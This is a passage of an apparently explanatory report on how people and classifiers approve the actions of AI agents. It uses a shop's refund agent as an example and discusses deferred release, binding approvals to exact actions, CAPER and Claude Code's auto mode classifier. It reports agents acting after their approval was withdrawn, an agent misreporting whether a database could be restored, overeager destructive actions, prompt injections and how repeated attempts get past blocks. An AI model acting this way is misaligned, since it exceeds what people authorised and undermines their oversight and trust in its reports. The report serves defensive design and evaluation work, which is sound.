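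Having participants write rules beforehand weakened the protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at the moment of action, and they then approved more. Selection explains part of the difference in the table, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't receive its prompts. It can't explain all of the difference, because this group stopped only about 40% of the overreaching actions even with the automatic blocks included. Yan extended recruitment for this group after the random assignment and calls the analysis of these approvals exploratory.

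### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

Lawmakers have addressed the same weakness under the name automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems for ranking job applicants but probably not the shop's refund agent. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply such systems in a form that enables the people who oversee them to:

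- understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Providers must do this as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

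None of these rules apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date as 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted this year postponed it. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

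The right to override and the stop button suit an approver's needs. The button would have been of some use to Summer Yue, who had to run to her computer to stop OpenClaw. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker remedy. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents differs from knowing about one's own bias, and the survey can't establish cause, but it gives no reason to expect that a warning will keep people reading what they approve.

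The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a similar criticism based on the text of the law. It argues that the awareness duty is hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Adding a second reviewer doesn't solve the problem either if both are tired. If two people each independently refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, at least one of them would refuse about 25% of the commands.

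### Asking less often

Designers can instead change what the approver sees and how often. One option is to have people approve a plan before the work starts, when they have one document to read and can still change the approach easily. The 39% rejection rate makes this attractive. But a plan to "remove the old test data" may be sound while the command that follows would delete the live database, so plan approval can't replace a check on the most serious actions. Tying each approval to one exact action prevents this mismatch. The agent should also pause when it departs from the plan. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of the people who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested wanted such a pause, compared with 34% of the others.

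Another option is to ask only about severe actions. Microsoft argued for this in a response to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Some dangerous actions will then escape review. If a rule sends a share *q* of the dangerous actions to a person, and she refuses a share *r* of those, she stops *q × r* of all dangerous actions. The user with 200 prompts was asked about every action and stopped 8% of the dangerous ones. Suppose a severity rule reduces her prompts to ten a day and sends her 80% of the dangerous actions, and she now refuses 60% of those, about the rate in Yan's first group. She would then stop 48% of the dangerous actions. At that refusal rate, the rule would need to send her only about 13% of them for her to stop as many as when she was asked about everything.

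The 60% figure comes from people in a different situation, and asking people fewer questions does not guarantee that they will pay more attention. Yan also tested a group in which a model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant. These participants refused 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the group that decided on all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the benefit should appear when people would otherwise face dozens.

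If users decide what counts as severe, the frequent questions may return, since many of Yan's participants chose "ask" for nearly everything. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the commercial agents it reviews often offer only one alternative to asking the user, a model reviewer over which the user may have little or no control. A fixed rule set by the owner avoids both problems. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied set their firmest limits on sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task, and that list is a reasonable first draft of such a rule. The €50 limit already covers most of what the shop needs from such a rule.

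An approval request should also show its effect in a form that people can check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect line-by-line comparisons of changed code less often approved destructive commands, access to secrets and personal data, and changes to production systems without scrutiny. Careful people may both inspect code changes and scrutinize risky requests, so Wu and colleagues treat the idea that previews help as a hypothesis to test.

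A cap on the number of questions is a cruder measure. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and its model implies that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about some. In its example, a guard that sends its reviewer five hundred actions a day does worse than one that sends five. This is a modelling result, like the approval budget that Aljumaily and colleagues simulated, and neither shows what cap the shop should choose. The software must hold or deny any request above the cap, because otherwise the cap would become a way to get unapproved refunds.

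The same applies when nobody answers. In auto mode, Claude Code asks the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running from a script with no one to ask, it ends the process. The shop's agent can treat a refund request as refused if nobody answers within ten minutes. If it instead paid refunds unless someone objected, a refund would go out unreviewed whenever the staff member had gone home. Mrs Visser would still be without her €400, so the shop should keep the unanswered request where the next person on shift will find it.

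## Deferred release of prepared actions

With deferred release, the agent fully prepares an action that takes effect only after a later decision. If Mrs Visser's €400 refund goes into a queue for the next shift, the agent can get on with other emails, and whoever reads the request doesn't have to decide while a customer waits at the till.

With immediate approval, the payment usually follows the decision within moments. In a queue, it can wait for hours, and in that time a colleague may pay the customer, the owner may change her mind, or the customer may decide to keep the machine. Most of the work in building a deferred release goes into making sure that the approval is still appropriate when the payment goes out.

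### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

Software makers use words such as "pending", "staged" and "undo" for arrangements that protect a shop in very different ways. The arrangements differ most clearly in what happens to a prepared action if nobody does anything.

| Arrangement | Example | If nobody acts | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held action | A draft email, a refund queue, a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) | Nothing happens | Payments, messages to outsiders, publication |
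| Timed delay | An email program that waits 30 seconds before sending | The action takes effect | Actions the owner would release without review anyway |
| Trial run | A command that runs in a copy of a project | The change stays provisional | Changes to files and databases that software can copy |
| Undo after the fact | Restoring a deleted record from a backup | The effect stands | Changes in systems that keep old versions |

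Only the held action and the trial run count as deferred release as this report defines it. A timed delay needs no decision, so it is automatic release with a chance to object. Undo comes after the action has taken effect.

Nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it, or a password once a stranger has it. A shop can ask a customer to return a refund, but that requires a new payment, which the customer can refuse to make. Actions like these should be held in a queue before release. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, another set of lecture slides, recommends releasing reversible local changes automatically, requiring a person to approve the exact action for emails and published grades, and requiring two people or an emergency procedure for deleting data.

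Preparing an action can itself have effects. For example, opening a pull request often starts automated tests that run the proposed code, so a programmer has to check what even a draft triggers.

### The €180 refund

Mr Bakker has sent back a food processor that cost €180. The shop pays its approved refunds at noon each day. Following the sequence in the UT Austin slides, the refund goes through six steps:

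1. At 8:40, the agent prepares the exact intent, which is to refund €180 to the card that paid for order 5127. Code checks that the order exists and that the agent may request refunds.
2. The software adds a snapshot of the facts the refund depends on. Mr Bakker paid €180, the shop has refunded €0 so far, and the food processor is back in the warehouse.
3. At 9:00, Femke, a member of staff, reads the request and approves it.
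4. At noon, the payment service compares the snapshot with the order as it now stands.
5. If they match, the service pays the €180 and marks the approval as used.
6. The service stores a receipt with the payment provider's transaction number, the approver's name and the facts it rechecked.

But at 11:00, Mr Bakker comes into the shop, and a colleague who hasn't looked at the queue refunds him at the till. At noon, Femke's approval is still genuine, and the amount, order and card are still what she approved. The only change is that the shop has already refunded the €180. A service that skips the fourth step pays Mr Bakker twice. With the recheck, the service stops and shows Femke what has changed.

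In such a case, UT Austin advises preparing a new intent and never extending the old approval to cover the changed action. Suppose the colleague had refunded only €50 at the till. The agent could then propose refunding the remaining €130, but it would need a new approval even though the sum is smaller, because Mr Bakker may have accepted the €50 as a full settlement.

The receipt must come from the payment service because the agent's own account is weak evidence of what happened. Replit's agent, for example, was wrong about whether anyone could restore Lemkin's database.

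### Rechecking at the moment of payment

The recheck can fail if it comes even slightly before the payment. If the service checks the order at 11:59:58 and the colleague pays a second later, the service still pays Mr Bakker a second time. The check and the payment therefore have to be one operation that nothing can interrupt.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested several kinds of check on a service that changes support tickets while a separate service keeps the approvals. In the tests, someone withdrew the approval but the ticket stayed the same. A check that the ticket was unchanged let the unauthorised change through every time. Rereading the approval before the change caught earlier withdrawals but missed any that came between the rereading and the change. A short-lived, single-use permit caught both. The approval service issued it, and the ticket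 service used it up in the same operation as the change. However, a permit can remain usable after a withdrawal until it expires.

The shop can do something similar if the till and the payment service share one order record. Whichever starts a refund first checks and marks the record in a single operation, so the other finds the mark when it checks. If the colleague hands over cash without recording it, no recheck will detect the refund.

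When an agent acts on an approval that has been withdrawn, the violation is easy to miss because the task still looks successful. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change. Five models attempted each task once. In 13 of the 15 runs, the agent made the change anyway, and the benchmark's scorer gave it full marks each time because the scorer checks only the final database. An owner therefore can't rely on an agent's benchmark score to judge whether the agent respects withdrawn approvals. When the service checked the permission together with the change, no unauthorised change went through, but that result follows from the design.

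Telling the agent that approval has been withdrawn helps, at least with stronger models. In a second set of tasks, the prompt stated that a change was permitted only while the approval and its conditions still held, and one or the other then changed partway through. Without notice of this, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change to complete 25 of 36 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With notice, the numbers fell to one and zero. When the models had to look up the status themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol's number fell to two but Sonnet's only to 22, because Sonnet looked in just 12 of the runs. Even if an agent always looks up the status, approval can be withdrawn after it last does so, so the payment service needs its own check.

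### What an approval has to name

European rules already require something close to this for online payments. The code a customer enters must be tied to one amount and one payee, both shown to the customer, and changing either invalidates the code. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply the same idea to agents. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and only if the approval covers exactly the action that runs.

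For Mr Bakker's refund, the approval needs seven parts:

| Part | Value | Possible result if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund | The approval releases a replacement as well |
| Arguments | €180 | The amount changes after Femke has read it |
| Target | Order 5127, original card | The money goes to another account |
| Version | €0 refunded so far, item returned | The shop pays after the colleague has paid |
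| Approver | Femke, logged in under her own account | Nobody can tell whether she had the authority |
| Expiry | 12:30 today | The approval releases a payment next month |
| Single use | A number that works once | A restart pays the refund again |

Software can tie an approval to the record of a prepared action with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from that record. If one character of the record changes, the digest changes too, and the approval no longer matches.

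In the sample code from UT Austin, an approval expires after 15 minutes. Femke's approval would then expire at 9:15, nearly three hours before the shop pays refunds. The shop could pay each refund as soon as someone approves it, which would also make a clash with the till less likely. If it prefers one daily payment run, it has to let approvals last longer and rely more on the recheck.

### Who writes the approval screen

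If the agent writes the text on Femke's screen, she may approve "refund for the food processor" while the actual call contains a different amount than she expects. The digest wouldn't prevent this, because it would match the call, which she never read. The shop's own code should therefore generate that text from the same record that the payment service will act on.

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers, giving each one 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they had only the agent's description of the action, and 98% when trusted code displayed the action. With the display, they also refused 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that the agent's description had left out. Without those refusals, they would have refused 2% of the harmless requests.

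No people took part, so the shop can't use the percentages to predict how well Femke would do. The argument still applies to her, because even a careful reader can't notice a change that the description leaves out. The screen can still show the agent's explanation if it is clearly labeled and kept separate. The explanation made almost no difference to the models once they could see the action, but a simulated approver who trusted the agent's words did no better with the improved display.

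The study also found that approving actions on a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted screen on the same computer. None of the attacks tested took over that computer's display, so a phone might still help against attacks that do. For a small shop, the result suggests building a trustworthy screen first and considering phones later.

### Approvals of different things

Several people may each approve a different part of Mr Bakker's refund. A warehouse worker confirms that the food processor came back, the bookkeeper confirms that €180 matches the invoice, and Femke approves the payment. Software that stores each of these as "approved: yes" could treat the warehouse worker's confirmation as permission to pay.

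Liu (2026), in *Beyond Object Validation*, proposes typed approvals to prevent this. Each approval specifies the kind of decision, the approver's role and the exact version of the item, and it can't replace another kind of approval unless a written policy allows that. Liu derived the proposal from his own systems and hasn't yet compared it with alternatives, but it is easy to adopt because the shop only needs to add one field to each record.

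Software can also go wrong by combining parts of two approvals of the same kind. Suppose Femke approves the refund at 9:00. At 10:00, a colleague corrects the price on the order, and the owner approves the corrected version but then withdraws her approval. If the software asks whether any approval is still live, Femke's is. If it asks whether any approval matches the current order, the owner's does. Both answers are yes, but nobody's live approval covers the order as it stands. In symbols, where *J* is an approval and *s* a requirement, the software has to check

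$$\exists J\ \forall s:\ \mathrm{met}(J,s)$$

and not merely

$$\forall s\ \exists J:\ \mathrm{met}(J,s).$$

One approval has to meet every requirement by itself. Santos-Grueiro showed violations of this rule only in cases built to produce them, so they may be rare in practice.

### How well existing products bind approvals

A developer who uses a ready-made library for agents might expect it to handle all this. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten such libraries, which they call runtimes. Where they could, they tested whether the action could change between the approval and its execution. Eight mechanisms allowed a measurement:

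- Three passed: OpenAI's Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval step for code, and the Python library for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.
- Google's ADK passed in part. It resisted changes through its documented interface, but not changes by someone who could write to its stored data.
- Four failed: LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and one of CrewAI's two mechanisms, though the auditors rated CrewAI's gap as minor.

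In five mechanisms, an approval worked only once during normal operation but worked again if the program returned to an earlier saved state. A shop that restores a backup after a crash could therefore pay the same refunds twice. None of the libraries kept an approval record that an outsider could verify, according to the auditors' reading of the code.

The auditors also propose a design of their own, so they have some interest in finding gaps. But they applied the same criteria to all ten libraries and tested nine, assessing the tenth, OpenClaw, only by reading its released code. The results describe default behaviour, which a careful developer can improve. A pass also covers less than the shop needs, because it means that €180 stays €180 but not that the library will detect the payment at the till. Santos-Grueiro found that neither LangChain's approval feature nor the OpenHands toolkit rechecks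 outside facts before running an approved call.

Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 security advisories, vendors' notices of a fault and its repair, for the agents OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. They point to the same two weaknesses. In 12, the approval never covered what the product did, even though nothing changed between approval and execution. In the other five, something changed after approval, such as the contents of an approved script, but the product still relied on the approval. Rechecking at execution would help with those five, while the 12 need an approval that names the action precisely.

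The advisories show that both failures occur in released products. The split of 12 to five is not a reliable measure of how often each occurs, because 13 of the advisories concern OpenClaw and vendors publish only the faults that someone finds.

### When the approved file stays the same

An approval can identify a file exactly but not cover most of what running it will do. For example, software teams often approve a workflow, a file that lists the steps for putting a new version of a program into use. The workflow may contain little more than a command to load settings from a dozen other files, and those settings control who gets access to what.

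In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) examined 5,251 commits (saved sets of changes) in 20 public repositories. Of the 542 commits that changed a file the approved run reads, 296 (55%) left the approved file itself untouched, so a check on that file alone would have accepted them. These were ordinary edits, with no attacker involved. One repository contributed 130 of them, and without it the share falls to 44%, which is still far too high for a check on one file to be adequate.

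The simplest remedy is to approve a complete snapshot of the repository and run exactly that snapshot. This works for a single release but not for standing approvals, which have to stay valid after unrelated edits. For those, Hossen recommends recording a digest of every file the run reads. The team would then have to approve again after about one commit in ten.

Someone still has to list the files, and the agent does not do this reliably. When two coding agents had to name the relevant files, 59 of their 62 records covered everything they should have. But one task produced five different sets in 16 attempts, and two of its records left out all 42 files that determined what the run would create. Those two records looked as complete as the others. Code should therefore get the list from the tool that loads the files, or use one that the team has reviewed.

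The shop would have this problem if Femke approved a program called "pay today's refunds" instead of the refunds themselves. The program could stay the same while the list it reads grew from eleven refunds to forty.

### Judging a command by its consequences

A system can run some actions provisionally and judge their effects before making them permanent. CAPER, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Shall We Approve?*, does this with each command from a coding agent. They built it because a command's text often reveals little about its effects. In their example, `make clean && make` removes temporary files in one project and deletes the source code in another, depending on a project file that the command reads.

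CAPER handles each command as follows:

1. It takes a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records what the command does, and keeps the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a report of at most 8 kilobytes, listing changed files, attempts to connect to the network, output and any reading of passwords or keys.
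4. A separate model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If that model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it blocks the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The decision here comes from a model, but a person could read the same report.

The team tested CAPER on SABER, a benchmark of 682 programming tasks with hidden dangers, and on YoloFS-Ext, a benchmark they made themselves. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file. Each task is paired with a safe version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

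| System | SABER: harm done | YoloFS-Ext: harm done | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

A further experiment separates the benefit of the report from the benefit of a strict approver. Without the report, the same approving model let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the effects from the code, harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with CAPER, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Observing the effects helped most in telling harmless commands from dangerous ones.

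YoloFS shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets the agent decide whether to undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and the harm remained in 33 of the other 36. On SABER, YoloFS did slightly worse than no approval at all, which Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute to leaks that can't be undone. This is good evidence that changes should be judged before they become permanent, and by something other than the agent that proposed them.

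The comparison gives CAPER some advantages. CAPER's designers wrote the benchmark on which it does best, and the harm in that benchmark is the kind CAPER observes most directly. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the figures aren't for the product as Anthropic ships it. When they replaced that classifier with CAPER inside Claude Code and kept the same model, harm still fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows how CAPER works.

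CAPER also reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%. The approving model took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, and the sandbox added about half a second for each allowed command. The same model took 3.3 seconds without the report, so most of the wait comes from using a model for approval.

The shop could use such a system when an agent updates its website, but not for refunds. CAPER can restore files in its own environment, but it can't recover money that has reached a customer's bank. A payment provider's test mode might confirm that the payment request is valid, but not that Mr Bakker is entitled to the refund.

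### What waiting costs

The longer an approval waits, the more likely it is that something has changed, and a strict recheck will reject some refunds over changes that don't matter. If the snapshot covers the whole order, a corrected telephone number is enough to invalidate Femke's approval. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, checks limited to the facts relevant to each action allowed all nine harmless cases that a broader check had refused. The programmer has to decide which facts are relevant, and leaving one out can allow the double payment again.

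Carrying out one approved action can also make another approval stale. Five models each proposed two changes to the same ticket, and an approver accepted both. The first change altered the ticket, so the second approval no longer matched its current state. In all five cases, LangChain applied the second change anyway, while a service that rechecked the ticket refused it. Refusal would be sensible for two partial refunds on one order, but merely annoying for a new address followed by a new telephone number. If the agent presents related changes as one request, the approver can judge their combined effect and the software can carry them out together.

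Other steps may depend on the held one. The agent might write to Mr Bakker that his refund is on its way while the refund is still in the queue. Under Liu's proposal, blocking an item also blocks everything that depends on it, unless someone removes the dependency and checks the rest again. The agent's email would have to wait with the refund or say only that a colleague will look at the request.

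In longer jobs, unreleased steps accumulate. If each of five steps builds on the one before and reviewers accept 90% of steps, they will accept all five only 59% of the time, assuming the decisions are independent. In the other 41%, any work that builds on a rejected step is wasted. An agent should therefore ask early about steps that much else depends on, and use the queue for actions at the end of a job.

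Finally, people tend to rush when clearing a queue. If Femke has ten minutes before closing and forty refunds to review, she has 15 seconds for each, and the fatigue can be worse than with immediate approval. An "approve all" button would let her release all forty with one click, without checking each one.

Unlike single prompts, a batch also lets a reviewer compare requests. Two refunds to the same card, which are easy to miss when they arrive three hours apart, are obvious on adjacent lines. To help the reviewer, the shop can sort the queue by customer, put large and unusual refunds first, and limit how many one person reviews at a time. Each refund should still get its own approval and recheck, so that a stale one isn't released and doesn't delay the other 39.

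### Why silence is not consent

If nobody clears a queue of prepared actions, its owner will be tempted to set a deadline after which they are all released. In its slides, UT Austin tells developers never to treat "operator unavailable" as implied permission. UT Austin doesn't justify the rule at length, but there is a good argument for it.

Silence is evidence of approval only if the person would have objected to a bad request. The software can't tell whether Femke is silent because she read the refund request and was content with it, or because she was ill, the notification failed or she hadn't decided.

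Suppose somebody reads a share *v* of the requests before the deadline and refuses a share *r* of the harmful ones she reads. If silence releases a request, the share of harmful requests that go out is 1 − *vr*. If only an approval releases it, the share is *v*(1 − *r*). The difference is

$$(1 - vr) - v(1 - r) = 1 - v,$$

which is exactly the share that nobody read. If Femke reads half the queue and refuses 60% of the harmful requests in it, a deadline releases 70% of all the harmful requests, while a queue that waits for approval releases 20% and keeps another 50% for later.

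A deadline also benefits whoever sends the most requests, because Femke reads a smaller share of a longer queue. If a refund turns out to be wrong, there is no approver to list on the receipt.

Most requests are harmless, and customers shouldn't have to wait because a member of staff is ill. To avoid delays, the queue can go to a second person, or the owner can raise the €50 limit for automatic release if they find it too low. In both cases, someone makes a decision. If refunds were instead released automatically after a deadline, those above the limit would go out on busy days without anyone approving them.

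Timed release is defensible when the owner has already decided that the action may go out without review. The permission comes from that decision, and the delay is an extra chance to catch a mistake. The shop could hold routine replies to customers for ten minutes so that anyone who notices an error can stop them. It could do the same with refunds below €50 if the payment service rechecks the order when the ten minutes are up.

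Carrying out an action when nobody has answered can also be defensible if waiting does more harm than acting and the action is easy to reverse. Suppose the agent suspects that a parcel is going to a stolen address and proposes keeping it in the warehouse. If nobody has answered by the time the van leaves at 17:00, the parcel should stay, because the shop can send it tomorrow but can't easily get it back once it has gone. The owner has to choose that default in advance for that kind of action, and the agent shouldn't be able to extend it to other kinds.

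## Automatic release by rules and classifiers

The shop's owner decided in advance that refunds of up to €50 may go out. When the agent pays a €45 refund, the code applies her rule and nobody reviews that payment. This saves her staff from checking hundreds of harmless refunds, but the occasional bad one also goes out unchecked.

Coding agents release actions automatically in three ways:

| What releases the action | How it works | Usual cause of a wrong release |
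|---|---|---|
| Allow rule | A program compares the tool call with a stored pattern | The pattern covers more than its author intended |
| Classifier | A model judges the call against written criteria and the user's messages | The model misjudges the danger or the user's consent |
| No check | The harness runs what the agent proposes | Any mistake by the agent |

The shop's €50 limit works as an allow rule. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, while its `bypassPermissions` mode runs almost everything unchecked. Anthropic says deny rules still block actions in that mode.

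### From one approval to a standing permission

Suppose a coding agent wants to download a file with the program `curl`. The user approves the command and chooses not to be asked again, so the harness stores an allow rule. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Abuse*, describe the result with sets. Let *S* be the actions that the sandbox permits without approval, *P* the stored allow rules, and ⟦π⟧ all the actions that a rule π matches. The actions that run without a question are then

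$$\mathcal{A}(P) = S \cup \bigcup_{\pi \in P} ⟦\pi⟧.$$

Accepting a new rule approves in advance every action that matches it, the set ⟦π⟧. In the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex, the approval prompt for a `curl` command can include an option to allow all later commands that begin with `curl`. The user has looked at one download from one address, but the rule covers any address and stays in force until someone removes it. The harness checks only whether a command matches the rule, not why the agent is running it.

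Yang and colleagues also found that untrusted content can influence which rules an agent proposes, so a user should judge the pattern in a proposed rule itself, even if the command that led to it is reasonable.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a hand-written allow rule, and many of them had very broad ones. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which can run any program it receives. These appear to be shares of all active users, but if they are shares of the rule writers, about half of the writers had such a rule. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had used `bypassPermissions` or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

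The shop's €50 rule is much safer because the owner chose its scope deliberately and can state the largest payment it will release.

### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch post from March 2026, presents the mode as a safer alternative to skipping permissions. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rules that it recognises as broad enough to let arbitrary code run. It doesn't edit the settings files, and the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

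Each tool call then goes through the following steps:

1. The program applies deny rules and explicit ask rules, which, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, come before the classifier.
2. It releases tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, along with calls that match the user's remaining allow rules.
3. It releases file edits inside the project folder, apart from the protected paths. Anthropic's reasons are that checking every edit would slow down ordinary programming and that users can review edits through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
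4. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations outside the project.

Anthropic calls the last three steps tiers. Only actions that reach the final tier cost the user any waiting time.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. The action runs if the verdict is to allow it; otherwise the classifier rereads the same material, reasons through the case and gives a final verdict. Only actions that look suspicious go through this slower second stage.

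The main agent can hand a task to another agent, called a subagent. Inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any action in that instruction would look authorised by the user. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts and reviews the subagent's actions when it returns its results.

### What the classifier reads

The harness shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations because the agent might argue that the user had implicitly agreed to something. It also withholds tool results, which makes it harder for the classifier to tell where a value came from.

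Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and tool results back made the classifier worse at handling overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

By August 2026, Anthropic had added selected facts to the classifier's input. The classifier now receives the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved changes. It also receives the repository's status (public, private or trusted) before the agent sends code there.

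A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like a prompt injection. An attack succeeds only if it misleads the agent despite any warning and the classifier accepts the resulting action.

### Criteria that users can change

Anthropic writes the part of the classifier's instructions that explains how to interpret actions and consent. Users and organisations can add to four lists:

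- `environment` describes the repositories, services and domains they trust. By default, the classifier trusts only the current repository.
- `soft_deny` contains actions to block unless an exception applies.
- `allow` contains the exceptions.
- `hard_deny` contains actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request.

The March version had more than twenty block rules. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent had no reason to trust, and skipping reviews or interfering with other people's work. Changing the agent's own permissions counted as weakening security.

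Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is now a hard denial, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A model still decides whether an action falls under a `hard_deny` entry, however, so an ordinary deny rule is firmer.

Anthropic doesn't let the classifier read these lists from a project's settings files, because a downloaded repository could otherwise contain its own exceptions. Developers can add to an organisation's lists but can't remove its entries.

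### What happens after a block

A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block.

Ordinary false alarms should rarely cause three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the limits that trigger a return to manual approval. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as in Anthropic's March test, an agent would need to attempt about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate twenty false blocks. Three in a row would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent. When a session reaches either limit, it is more likely that the agent keeps proposing something dangerous or that the classifier has misinterpreted the task.

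The limit of three still leaves a persistent agent some room. If each dangerous attempt has a 17% chance of getting through, the miss rate in the same tests, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

$$1 - 0.83^3 \approx 43\%.$$

The true figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one attempt is likely to block a similar one.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

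| Test set | Size | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The slower stage removes most false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions that the fast stage had caught. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

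The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday work and also the least certain. It is about nine missed actions out of 52, with a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used its overeagerness test set to tune the fast stage and compare designs, and classifiers often do somewhat worse on cases that weren't used to develop them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, which the request didn't cover. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits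 outweighed its drawbacks.

This is the same difficulty as with "take care of today's refunds" and the €400 espresso machine.

### Ten overeager actions in ten thousand

Suppose the shop's programmer uses Claude Code on the website for several months. The agent attempts 10,000 actions, ten of them overeager, and the March rates apply. The classifier wrongly blocks about 40 of the 9,990 ordinary actions. It blocks about eight of the overeager ones and releases about two, so only about one in six of its blocks is correct.

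If 100 of the 10,000 actions were overeager, the same classifier would still block about 40 harmless actions, but it would also block 83 overeager ones and release 17. Two-thirds of its blocks would then be correct.

In general, for *N* actions of which a share *d* is overeager,

$$\text{missed} = 0.17\,dN, \qquad \text{wrongly blocked} = 0.004\,(1-d)N.$$

Neither dataset supplies *d*. Anthropic collected the 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged one afterwards, and doesn't report how many sessions it searched. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing, and those may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

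A single accuracy score for the two sets combined would be meaningless, because it would depend on how many actions of each kind Anthropic tested. With about 40 wrong blocks among 10,000 ordinary actions and nine misses among 52 overeager ones, the classifier's accuracy would be 99.5%. If Anthropic had tested only 52 ordinary actions, the same classifier would have scored about 91%.

There is a similar problem with a figure from Gusto, a company that uses auto mode. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would also have about a 10% chance of at least one block. Without knowing how long the sessions were or what the classifier blocked, nobody can tell how many of the blocks prevented harm.

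### Apollo Research's retest

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones, with advice on how to stop them. Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the classifier again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

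On these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

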